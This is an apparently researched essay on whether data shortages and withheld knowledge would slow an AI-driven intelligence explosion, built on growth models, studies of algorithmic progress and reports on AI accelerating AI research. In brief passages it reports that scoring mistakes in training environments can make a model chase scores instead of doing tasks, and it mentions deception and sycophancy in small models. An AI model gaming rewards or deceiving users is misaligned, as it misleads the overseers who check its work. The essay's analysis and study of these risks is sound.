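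If a newcomer has to rediscover the knowledge by experiment, better choices about what to test will also help. In Luuk's model of research, if people pick the best available idea a tenth of the time, even an AI that always picks it needs at least a tenth as many tests per success, however rare good ideas are. The gain is smaller when plenty of ideas work, because choosing at random also succeeds quite often. In the earlier example, the more intelligent AI needed about a fifth as many tests as the less intelligent one. The same saving would cut the restricted work in the 100-week programme from 20 weeks to about 4, making the whole programme about 8 times faster instead of 3.6 times.

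Luuk's limit of ten is mostly a matter of definition. Nobody can pick the best idea more than 100% of the time, so the most an AI can gain depends on how often human researchers already pick it. The limit is ten if they do so 10% of the time, but 100 if they do so 1% of the time, and nobody has measured which figure is closer.

As the restricted share shrinks, most of the benefit comes late. With an elasticity of 0.5, cutting the share from 20% to 10% raises the ceiling from 5 to 10, while cutting it from 2% to 1% raises the ceiling from 50 to 100. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the slow parts of production weak links and argues that growth will accelerate only when AI has automated the vast majority of them. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same reasoning to argue for explosive growth. If AI automates a steady 1% of tasks every year, growth is slow at first and becomes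 extremely fast as the last tasks are automated. Withheld knowledge seems unlikely to become available at a steady pace, because the last few per cent will probably include the secrets that companies guard most closely.

### When AI improves AI

So far, AI has become faster for some outside reason. In a software intelligence explosion, progress also feeds back into the AI that produces it. Let *S* be the level of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed stock of computers can do with it. A simple equation for its growth is

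growth rate of *S* = *c* × *S*^(λ − β) / *h*

Here *c* sets the starting speed. When *S* doubles, the company has twice as much AI research labour, which multiplies progress by 2^λ. The return λ is usually below one because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Each doubling also leaves fewer easy improvements to find, which divides progress by 2^β. The data handicap *h* is one if missing data causes no delay, and 1.5 if it makes every step take 50% longer.

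Suppose, as an illustration, that λ − β is 0.1. The growth rate then rises by about 7% with every doubling of *S*, since 2^0.1 is about 1.07. A constant handicap does not change this. If *h* is always 1.5, every doubling takes 50% longer than it otherwise would, but each still takes less time than the one before. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that missing data would hinder every stage about equally, which would keep *h* roughly constant.

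The outcome is different if data become harder to get as AI improves. Suppose *h* grows in proportion to *S*^γ. The growth rate then depends on *S*^(λ − β − γ), and progress accelerates only if

λ > β + γ

If the cost of the necessary data rises by 10% with every doubling of *S*, γ is about 0.14. That is more than 0.1, so the growth rate falls by about 2.6% per doubling instead of rising by 7%. The next table applies these invented numbers to twenty doublings, with *c* chosen so that the first doubling takes a year when there is no handicap. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better.

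| | No handicap | Constant handicap of 1.5 | Handicap rising 10% per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 18 months | 12.6 months |
| First ten doublings | 7.5 years | 11.2 years | 11.8 years |
| Next ten doublings | 3.7 years | 5.6 years | 15.3 years |

The two handicaps cause almost the same delay over the first thousandfold improvement. A company with the constant handicap then makes the next thousandfold improvement in half the time, while a company with the rising handicap takes longer than it did for the first. The delay that missing data have caused so far is therefore a poor guide to whether they will stop an explosion. Comparing successive doublings to see whether the delay is growing is more informative.

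How fast the handicap can grow before progress decelerates depends on the ratio of λ to β, and published estimates of that ratio vary widely. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts it at 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52, and lists other central estimates between about 0.8 and 4. If λ is one and the ratio is 1.07, a handicap that grows by more than about 5% per doubling turns acceleration into deceleration. At a ratio of 2.52, it would have to grow by more than 50%. At 0.8, progress slows even with perfect access to data.

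The handicap can rise even if data does not become more expensive, as long as the supply of some necessary kind of data stays fixed while everything else grows. Whitfill and Wu work out the conditions for a fixed amount of computing power, and the same algebra applies to a fixed stock of data with share *w*. If the elasticity is one, progress accelerates only when (1 − *w*)λ exceeds β. With λ at 0.6, β at 0.5 and *w* at 0.2, (1 − *w*)λ is 0.48, so growth slows. An elasticity of one therefore removes the ceiling on research speed but does not guarantee an explosion. If the elasticity is below one and the share stays fixed, growth eventually slows unless ideas get easier to find as AI improves. Whitfill and Wu consider ideas getting easier to find fairly implausible, since it would mean that human researchers alone could have produced an explosion.

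These conditions assume that the restricted share never shrinks. Tadepalli drops that assumption for tasks that only people can do. In his model, the human-only share of AI research falls in proportion to *A*^(−μ), where *A* is the level of AI technology and μ measures how quickly AI learns new tasks. AI also becomes more efficient at the tasks it can already do, in proportion to *A*^η. An explosion then requires two things:

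λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

If AI becomes more efficient but doesn't learn new tasks, it eventually has to wait for people. If it only learns new tasks, a fixed number of computers must be spread over more and more work. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of 0.61 and estimates μ from METR's tests, which track the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. AI seems to learn new tasks more than three times as fast as the second condition requires, while efficiency only just meets the first. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. He warns against treating this figure as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy.

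An explosion is therefore still possible with an elasticity below one if the share of work that AI can't do shrinks quickly enough. The same is true of work that depends on withheld knowledge, but if extra researchers can't speed that work up, its share has to shrink faster. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would have to shrink twice as fast as Tadepalli's human-only share. METR's tests can't show whether it does, since they measure how long tasks take people, and a short task can still require a record that nobody will share.

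### Forecasts for the whole economy

Models of the whole economy can produce very different results from similar equations. Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which AI gradually automates the production of both goods and ideas. In one version, machines keep improving as fast as they have across American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than if growth had stayed at 2%. In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

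Jones and Tonetti also vary whether the last few tasks are ever automated. In the slower version, an economy that eventually automates every task and one that never automates 3% of them look the same for the next 75 years. Early growth figures might therefore be of little use in predicting whether a small amount of knowledge that stays withheld will eventually slow growth.

The results depend heavily on how quickly automation has proceeded in the past. Jones and Tonetti estimated this by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over, a method they call a "heroic measurement". When they halve the estimated rate, the calculated advantage of machines over people in American business falls from 3.6 percentage points of productivity growth a year to 0.1. The slower version also assumes that future AI will resemble the tractors, machine tools and office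 computers of the past 70 years, which people who expect an intelligence explosion dispute. Coey (2026) observes in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the two groups differ largely over how serious a constraint weak links are.

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as output rising by at least 30% a year, so a fivefold rise is explosive only if it takes about six years or less, while a hundredfold rise can take 17 years. They consider objections based on bottlenecks and on AI's need for large amounts of data, and judge each unlikely to prevent explosive growth. But they accept that if AI could not do a quarter of all tasks and the elasticity were about a third, output could rise only eightfold and growth might stay below 30%.

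In response to the objection about data, they argue that automation could take decades only if tasks differed enormously in how much computing and data they need. They think that even a ten-billionfold gap in training computation between the first economically important AI and full automation would take at most 30 to 40 years to close. This argument is good for tasks where AI needs more practice, because better software and cheaper chips reduce the cost of practice. It is weaker when an owner withholds the data, since more computing power can make up for the missing data only if AI can simulate or rediscover what the owner knows.

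None of these models has a variable for who holds the data. *GATE* (2025), a detailed model of AI and growth from the research group Epoch AI, lets users change the elasticity between tasks, the returns to research and the cost of building factories quickly. It treats AI progress as the product of computing power and better algorithms, and leaves out the quantity and quality of data. Epoch AI lists this omission as a limitation and recommends adding data requirements and availability to test whether they would noticeably slow automation. It also says there is very little evidence on many key parameters, including how easily one task can replace another. To account for withheld knowledge, a modeller would also have to distinguish data that AI developers can produce by spending more on computers from data they can get only with somebody's consent.

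## Data limits on AI that improves AI

In a software intelligence explosion, an AI company could use most of the data involved without anyone's consent, including its code and its researchers' messages debating experiments. But it would struggle to find data good enough to improve an AI that already works as well as its staff. Forethought examined this problem in September 2026 and concluded that it would slow an explosion but not prevent progress from accelerating.

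### Three shortages and three phases

Forethought distinguishes shortages in the quantity, quality and coverage of data. The shortage is one of quantity if an AI company needs more of what it already has, such as programming exercises of the same difficulty. It is one of quality if the company's examples show the right skill at too low a level, as students' solutions to a hard problem might. It is one of coverage if the examples leave out a skill altogether. For example, a thousand finished financial models don't show how anyone built them.

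These shortages could delay progress while companies are still automating AI research, during the explosion itself, or afterwards, when AI has to learn thousands of jobs across the economy. Forethought is least confident about the period before AI can do AI research. It thinks limits on the amount and quality of text already somewhat reduce the benefit of larger training runs, and accepts that missing data might significantly delay automation. There is plenty of code for AI to learn from, but there are far fewer records of researchers deciding which experiment to run. If skills learned in one reinforcement learning environment carry over poorly to other tasks, companies may have to record researchers' screens and build separate environments for most parts of the job.

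Once AI matches human AI researchers, Forethought expects the quantity of data to matter little. Better software means getting the same ability from less computing power and less data, and researchers can reuse the same text in every experiment. An AI company can also see where its AI fails at real AI research and design training to correct those failures. But Forethought expects two slowdowns, one from too little high-quality data and one from gaps in what the data covers.

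### When the AI is better than the experts

AI companies currently improve their data mostly by finding or buying the work of people who are better at a task than the AI. They filter out bad web pages, pay experts for demonstrations and build environments from software that people have already written. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for training. Because these methods all draw on existing human skill, they can raise the quality of the data only to the level of the best people, which Forethought calls the human-quality ceiling.

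To go further, a company has to make training examples better than any person has produced. It can let the AI think about a problem for much longer than usual, keep the best solution and train the next model to reach it quickly. The next model can then find even better solutions when it also thinks for longer. But this takes computing power that the company could have used for experiments, whereas a banker's demonstration costs only a few hours' pay.

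A company can also set problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Experts already write tasks they couldn't solve themselves, as long as they can recognise a correct solution. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, for example, passed a mechanical check and could now serve as training material that no mathematician supplied.

Forethought therefore expects progress to slow once, when AI passes the ceiling, but not to stop. It adds that data in many fields have been close to the ceiling for some time. If progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small. This argument is stronger for programming and mathematics, where results are easy to check, than for choosing a research direction, where a company may learn whether it chose well only after months of work.

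### New techniques that nobody has written about

Current models are trained on 100,000 to a million times as many words as a person reads or hears in a lifetime. Their training data covers the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs as well as in the original paper. If AI invents a successor to the Transformer, the only text about it at first will be what the AI itself has written, so an AI that matched human researchers on the old techniques might be worse than they are at using the new one.

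Forethought calls this the paradigm tax. A company could deal with it by having AI write many varied examples, or by finding training methods that need fewer. It could also avoid the new technique, but would lose the benefit. Forethought expects the tax to matter until AI learns about as efficiently as people do. After that, AI should have the advantage, because people won't have years of experience with a new technique either, and thousands of copies of an AI can practise it at once.

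Experiments support the idea that one write-up isn't enough for a model to learn to use a piece of knowledge. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model often could not use a piece of knowledge after seeing it 100 times in the same words. When the researchers rewrote it in varied forms, the model could answer questions about it. AI can do this rewriting cheaply, so knowledge found in only one paper may be at less of a disadvantage than the contrast with millions of web pages suggests.

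But rewriting a text doesn't add information that the original left out. Much of what a tutorial adds to a paper, such as which settings make training fail and which steps don't matter, comes from using the technique. The builders of the TEA laser lacked this kind of detail. An AI company would have to run experiments to discover it, although it could record every experiment, including the failures.

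### Training on a model's own output

Models trained on text written by earlier models can lose information. Suppose one document in 10,000 describes a rare fault, and a model writes 10,000 documents to train its successor. Even if each new document has the correct 1-in-10,000 chance of mentioning the fault, the chance that none does is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. In that case, a successor trained only on those documents won't learn about the fault, and neither will later models trained only on its output. Over several generations, rare subjects disappear from the training data.

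*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes a series of language models, each trained on text from the one before. The models got worse with each generation, but much less so when a tenth of the original human text stayed in the training data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) reports that models deteriorated when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to that data.

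AI companies can avoid this kind of collapse by keeping their human text, which they have no reason to throw away. But keeping the old text only preserves what people already knew. To learn something new, a company needs information from outside the model. For example, a model can gain such information by writing 100 programs, running them all and keeping the ten that work, because running the programs shows which ones work.

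Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has warned that a scoring mistake in even one of them can encourage a model to chase scores instead of doing the task. Today an expert can find such a mistake by reading the model's work, but this becomes harder when the work is too advanced for the expert to follow. Bad data may therefore become harder to detect just as companies come to depend on AI-generated data.

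### Does every step get the same handicap?

A data shortage would stop AI progress from accelerating only if it slowed progress by a growing factor, and Forethought expects that factor to stay about the same. In its example, AI without a shortage takes four months to become somewhat better than people and one more month to become superintelligent. With a shortage, these steps take six months and one and a half months, so progress still accelerates. Forethought reasons that once AI has passed the level of human experts, it can't draw on them for either step, so their absence doesn't make the second step harder relative to the first.

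In a footnote, Forethought considers the possibility of the opposite effect. Data might become gradually harder to improve as they approach the ceiling, so past progress would already include a series of small delays. These delays would end after the ceiling, and progress would accelerate more than its history suggests. Forethought finds a single sharp change more likely, because copying an expert's skill is so different from creating a better one.

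A third possibility is that the handicap grows for a while and then levels off. Human writing becomes useless only gradually, since a successor to the Transformer would probably still share some of its mathematics and code. Suppose each step of progress replaces half of the techniques that human writing still covers, and that losing this writing completely would make a step take 50% longer. The table shows how many months each step would take if each would otherwise be 25% or 10% shorter than the last.

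| Step | Human writing still relevant | Handicap | If steps shorten by 25% | If steps shorten by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.25 | 11.3 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 25% | 1.38 | 9.3 | 13.4 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 1.44 | 7.3 | 12.6 |
| 5 | 6.25% | 1.47 | 5.6 | 11.6 |

The growing handicap hardly matters when the underlying acceleration is strong, but when it is weak, progress slows at first and doesn't exceed the speed of the first step until the fifth. Someone watching the third step might wrongly conclude that no explosion was coming. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that Forethought can be right about the long run even if the handicap isn't equal at every stage.

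Checking could create a growing handicap. While AI is only slightly better than people, experts can still correct many of its mistakes. Later, the company has to rely on tests, and it will probably use up the quick ones early. If each further improvement takes a longer or more expensive experiment to confirm, the handicap rises with every step. In the growth equation, when the returns to research are only slightly above the threshold, a rise in the handicap of only a few per cent for each doubling of software quality can turn acceleration into deceleration.

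Forethought says it would be surprised if the two slowdowns more than doubled the length of the explosion, though this is a judgement rather than a calculation. If each slowdown made every step take 50% longer and the two compounded, the explosion would take 2.25 times as long. To stay within a doubling, each could add no more than about 41%. Whether the slowdowns are that small depends partly on how much past progress came from better data.

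### How much "algorithmic progress" is better data

Researchers usually define algorithmic progress as the fall in the computing power that a model needs to reach a given level of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 tests into one ability score for each model and fitted the equation

ability = *k* × log(computing power) + *b*

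Better software raises *b*, which rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. Since *k* averaged 0.168, the computing power needed for a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from hardly any progress to a factor of 50 depending on which family of models Ho and colleagues used to calculate *k*. They also did not separate algorithms from training data, so the sixfold gain includes improvements in both.

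Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI's abilities in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. This makes the source of software progress more important but doesn't identify it, because either better code or better text can lower the loss.

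The figures show that reinforcement learning contributed a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same loss, 0.279, but scored 130 and 140.5 on Anthropic's internal index of general ability. Reinforcement learning depends on well-made environments, which Forethought classifies as data.

Recent loss figures are also evidence against a growing shortage of text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. However, OpenAI measured the loss on its own private code, where its models may have improved more than elsewhere. 机器之心 notes that improvement in general ability did not accelerate nearly as much.

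A more direct test varies the data and the model design separately. Millidge (2025) proposed such an experiment in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, after arguing from experience that data would account for most of the gains. He noted that the Chinese model Qwen3 performs far better than the older Llama 2 despite having almost the same design, and attributed the difference to training data aimed at the skills that tests measure.

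*Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment of this kind. The researchers took a public model design and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models using different combinations of the two. Newer data cut the computing power needed for a given test score by a factor of 12.0, and newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps mean equal multiples, data accounted for about two-thirds of the total. The two gains overlapped, so changing both together gave an improvement of about 15 times over the six years, or 1.57 times a year, rather than the 44 times expected from multiplying 12.0 by 3.7.

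Experiments with small models may exaggerate the value of clean data, because such models have little room to store useless text. But *Physics of Language Models* cites training runs by the chipmaker Nvidia that used roughly 5,000 times as much computing power as the largest runs in the experiment, and data mattered there too. Models trained on three public collections of text had average scores of 60.1, 57.0 and 53.2, a wider spread than the gain from the change in model design that the paper was studying. The best collection included text that AI had rewritten in varied forms.

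Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a different account of the longer history. They tested well-known changes one at a time and found that most gave small gains. Two changes, the switch to the Transformer from an earlier design and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it reads, accounted for 88% of the progress they could explain (again on a logarithmic scale). Both became more valuable as companies used more computing power. They left out the gain from better data because they considered published estimates, which go up to threefold, too uncertain. Fogelson has since stressed that they don't claim data explains the rest of the progress, and that they measured loss, not performance on tests.

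The two sets of results are compatible. Gundlach and colleagues held the text fixed and included the years before the Transformer, while the later experiment began in 2019, when the Transformer was already in use. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that better data and larger training runs were both important, but neither fully explains how fast software has improved.

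If two-thirds of recent progress came from data, Forethought's estimate looks reasonable but uncertain. If data improved half as fast after AI passed the human-quality ceiling, and nothing else changed, overall progress would slow by a third and each step would take about 50% longer. If data stopped improving completely, progress would slow by two-thirds and each step would take three times as long.

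Data limits are unlikely to completely stop AI from improving AI. Most of the data gains in the experiment came from better filtering of web pages, and *Pretraining progress is mostly data* credits the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt with observing that automated researchers could find such improvements by trial and error. But filtering selects from a fixed stock of human text, so each success leaves less to gain. The experiment did not test whether synthetic data could extend that stock.

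If larger training runs were responsible instead, the problem would be computing power, which stays roughly fixed in a software intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this would probably reduce the estimates only a little. In his invented example, a company trebles its computing power in a year and calculates that its new algorithms are about 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones. If it tested the new algorithms with the old amount of computing power, it might find them 2.5 times as efficient. The correction is modest because the company compares models only a year apart. AI companies have the records needed to check this, and Davidson asks them to publish the results.

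### Research judgement

Good researchers know which experiments are worth running, but they often can't explain how they know. Some of this judgement is what Collins calls relational knowledge, which they could write down, such as a list of ideas that failed. Some is closer to Polanyi's examples, such as when someone who has watched hundreds of loss curves sees that one looks wrong. One reader of Forethought's analysis suggested that an intelligence explosion may be difficult before AI learns as efficiently as people, because researchers have to keep updating their judgement as the field changes, and each new technique starts with few examples to learn from.

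AI companies can use their records of past experiments to train models to judge proposed ones. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) gives a model the full description of a proposed training experiment, sometimes with the results of earlier ones, and asks it to predict how much the proposed change will help. The model can't search the web or run anything. Every finished experiment has a known result, so a company with many thousands of old experiments already has both the questions and the answers. University researchers who read only published papers see far fewer failed experiments.

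AI has done badly on tests of judgement that lack such clear answers. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' verdicts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would do at least that well about one time in thirty. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The newer models were better at most other things, so general progress doesn't seem to have improved this skill.

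A small weakness in judging pairs can become a large one when there are many ideas. Suppose a company picks one of 16 proposals by a knockout, and the judge chooses correctly between the best proposal and any rival 77% of the time. The best proposal then has a 35% chance (0.77^4) of surviving all four rounds. The chance falls to 13% if the judge is right 60% of the time, and to about 6% if the choices are random. But the experts in TASTE judged the proposals without trying them, so a model that disagreed with the experts may sometimes have been right.

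Poor judgement matters less when tests are quick and need little compute. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents could measure each fault, so they could try a method, check the score and try again. Their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The result is strong evidence that AI can do research when it has a reliable score and small models to practise on. When each test requires training a large model for weeks, researchers can make far fewer attempts, so their ability to choose well matters much more.

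### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

If missing data were seriously delaying the automation of AI research, AI companies should see little benefit from their own models. Reports from the companies differ. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) describes an October report in which Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal measure of ability had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind attributed the unusually high score of a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and greater investment in its organisation.

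In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI's contribution may have changed in the weeks between the October report and the interview, or he may have been counting help that the report described as too small to show up in the trend. The report is the better evidence for the period it covers because it gave figures and the interview did not.

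*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a much larger effect that METR found at Anthropic. From October 2025 to October 2026, the abilities of Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as in the previous year, and METR thought AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. In the public version of METR's report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for crediting AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the full report.

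Cotra calculates that researchers must have become far more than twice as productive. Progress also depends on larger training runs, so software would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and computing power matter equally in finding better software, then

speed of software progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, a twofold speed-up takes four times as much labour, and a threefold speed-up takes nine times as much. Cotra's best guess, which allows for easy ideas running out, is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about twelve times. The calculation assumes that extra labour can partly make up for a lack of experiments. If it does so less well than assumed, a speed-up would take even more labour.

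Forethought thinks an explosion would start when a company could make about as much progress with only its AI as with only its human researchers. It guessed that the AI and researchers together might then supply ten times as much labour, making software progress about three times faster and overall progress about twice as fast. If Cotra's figures are right, Anthropic got close to that point with the data it had. But people may still be supplying the judgement for which there is little training data, and Forethought expects them to keep doing so at first.

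*My picture of the present in AI* gives lower estimates, with AI making engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of the work and experiments still need computing power. It guesses that Google DeepMind gained less than its rivals because its models were worse at programming and acting as agents. This could explain some of the difference between Google's report and METR's. It would also mean that the gain depends heavily on how good a company's own AI is, so small leads could grow.

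### Secrets between AI companies

AI companies keep their training methods, data and experimental results from each other, so each repeats some of the others' failures. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tried to measure how much these secrets matter by estimating how well each company's models performed for the computing power used to train them. It covered 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Some developers needed up to 61 times less computing power than small developers did for the same result. But among the most capable models, computing power explained 80 to 90% of the differences in performance, so secret methods could account for little of them.

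This seems to conflict with Kaplan's view that algorithmic progress has dominated. Mertens and colleagues had no data on the models of late 2025 and 2026, when software may have become more important. They also had to rely on public figures for the computing power used in training. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says outsiders tend to overestimate how much computing power the company's models took to train. If outsiders made the same mistake with earlier models, Mertens and colleagues would have attributed gains to computing power that actually came from secret methods.

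Employees who leave a company take some of its secrets with them. Contrary Research recounts that former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, among them Kaplan, McCandlish and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice president of research. They could not legally take OpenAI's files, but they would still have remembered which experiments had failed. By November 2026, Anthropic's best released model scored 179.4 on Anthropic's internal index, slightly above the 176.4 of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, though Anthropic tested the two under different conditions. The founders' success doesn't show how much OpenAI's secrets helped them, since talented researchers might have done as well without them.

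Rivals also catch up from outside. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 points of each other on a scale where the leaders gained 0.55 points a year, a gap of four to five months. The ten included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Models that anyone can download are somewhat further behind. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the best of them six to seven months behind the leaders in hacking and other cyber skills as of October 2026.

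One reason for the short gap is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example cited by Epoch AI, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and took about 3% as much computing power to train. Distillation passes on skills even when the stronger model's owner never revealed where those skills came from. But it mostly helps a developer catch up, and the leader still has to find its next improvement another way.

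Catching up with a poorly designed model is also easier than catching up with a well-designed one. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests in its title that followers can reach an existing level of ability with about one-sixtieth as much computing power each year. A commenter objected that the estimate relied partly on models whose developers had used huge amounts of computing power to make up for inefficient methods. Matching a leading Claude, GPT or Gemini model would probably be harder.

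An intelligence explosion could make a lead of a few months much more valuable. If progress doubles in speed, a six-month lead equals a year of progress at the old rate. A leading company could also keep its best models to itself, so that rivals couldn't learn from their answers. In November 2026, Anthropic already had an unreleased model that scored 186.3, almost seven points above its best public model. Employees can still leave with what they know, but as AI does more of the research, they may know a smaller share of what the company has learned.

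## Learning the rest of the economy's work

An AI company could automate its own research and still have an AI that knows little about most other jobs. During a software intelligence explosion, the company would train its AI mainly on AI research and similar work such as programming and mathematics. The AI would not learn how a particular insurer settles claims or how a particular chip factory keeps its machines running. How soon it could do such jobs depends on how much experience it needs to learn each one and whether the people with that experience will share it.

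### Learning methods carry over better than skills

Forethought accepts that trained models often cope badly with new tasks, but argues that learning methods carry over well. A neural network trained only on chess can't play Go, yet the same method, AlphaZero, mastered both games. Researchers designed the Transformer for text, and it also worked for images, sound and robot control. Similarly, a physicist who can't practise medicine could have learned it with the same brain.

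The human brain evolved for hunting on the savanna, yet it can learn string theory. Forethought thinks AI companies would be much better placed than evolution was to produce this kind of general learning ability, because they could deliberately look for methods that carry over to new tasks. They could develop a method on programming and mathematics problems, test it on something very different, such as the game World of Warcraft or an awkward government computer system, and keep the changes that helped there too.

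AlphaZero is limited evidence that AI can learn the rest of the economy's work, because it learned by playing millions of games against itself, with exact rules and a clear result each time. Nobody can let an AI run a real chip factory millions of times to learn what works. Transformers have been applied to messier subjects, but usually with huge amounts of data. Even if the same learning method works in every field, some fields may not have enough examples for it.

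Forethought expects that by the end of the explosion, AI will need far fewer examples and be at least as sample-efficient as people, who show that such efficiency is possible. AI companies might achieve this with better training methods, although Forethought is unsure how much the sample efficiency of training has improved so far. They might also rely on in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from its input without any change to its weights. This already takes far fewer examples than training, but it is less flexible than human learning and doesn't work over such long periods. AI companies could also expand a little real data into a lot of synthetic data, or have AI search for completely new methods.

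### Three centuries of work in four months

An AI as sample-efficient as a person would need no more experience to learn a job than a person does. Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing head-mounted cameras for four months. This would capture about 333 years of work per job, which Forethought rounds down to 300. The official list that Mercor used to compare AI tests has 923 American occupations. Covering all of them would take 923,000 people, and paying each of them $5,000 for the inconvenience would cost about $4.6 billion, which a large technology company could afford.

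With this much recorded experience, Forethought could be somewhat wrong about sample efficiency and the recordings would still be enough. If a newcomer takes two years to become good at a job, an AI that needed 100 times as much experience would need 200 years, which the recordings would cover. But an AI that needed 100,000 times as much would need 200,000 years, and today's language models read at least 100,000 times as many words as a person does.

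The arithmetic also wrongly equates a thousand short recordings with one long career. Cameras that run in the chip factory from January to April won't record a failure in August. The recordings may also miss rare events if the engineers all work in a few factories. Suppose each factory has a certain fault once every ten years on average. If the 1,000 engineers work in 20 factories, the recordings cover only 6.7 years of factory operation, and the chance that they show the fault at least once is 1 − e^(−0.67), or about 49%. If the engineers work in 1,000 different factories, the recordings should contain about 33 examples.

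Recordings are less useful for jobs where the results of decisions take a long time to appear. A camera can film a manager approving a new product, but she may not know for three years whether she was right. The AI company could study old decisions instead, but it would need the employer's records. Experts also seldom make beginners' mistakes, so recordings of them contain few examples of how to recover from one. An apprentice learns this by trying the work while somebody corrects her, and an AI would probably need similar practice.

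Some jobs have fewer than 1,000 workers. If only one engineer knows a particular machine, four months of recording produce four months of experience. Forethought concedes that AI would learn such roles more slowly, by shadowing the person who does them. The recording scheme is best suited to work such as customer support or bookkeeping, where thousands of people handle similar cases and soon learn the results.

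### Would companies share what they know?

The scheme also needs employers' permission. Most healthy companies refuse to let AI developers train on their records today, and Forethought says the most successful way to sell AI to businesses is to promise never to train on their data. It expects this to change after an explosion, because the gain from combining a company's data with very capable AI would be far larger. An AI company could offer more than the owner expected to earn by keeping the data, and could pay in its own shares.

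For example, a chipmaker worth $10 billion might sell its records for $12 billion if they would add $30 billion to the value of the whole industry. But the AI company buying them has to collect at least $12 billion of that gain to break even. If several developers offer similar models, competition will lower their prices, and customers will keep most of the gain. The deal then fails even though it would benefit the economy as a whole.

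Forethought puts more weight on exclusive deals, in which an AI company would train a model on one chipmaker's data and let only that chipmaker use it. The chipmaker would keep its advantage and could automate its work, so it would have much less reason to refuse to share its data. But Forethought accepts that AI would learn more slowly this way than if companies pooled their data.

The chipmaker may still not trust the AI company to keep its promise. *Conditional Recall*, a 2025 paper, describes this as a commitment problem, in which nobody can credibly promise not to exploit information after seeing it, and confidentiality agreements are costly and hard to enforce. One remedy is to train the model on the chipmaker's own computers, so the data never leave. Forethought thinks this would also ease many legal difficulties, and points out that companies already store sensitive data with outside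 cloud providers. It doubts the law would be a strong barrier, but accepts that legal requirements could cause real delays in heavily regulated industries.

Employees could resist as well, since their recordings would train the AI that replaces them. A chief executive can order staff to wear cameras, but an engineer who wants to keep her job can leave her best methods out of the recording. Companies would also have to trust the AI enough to use it, and many are slow to adopt new technology.

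### Holding out for a better price

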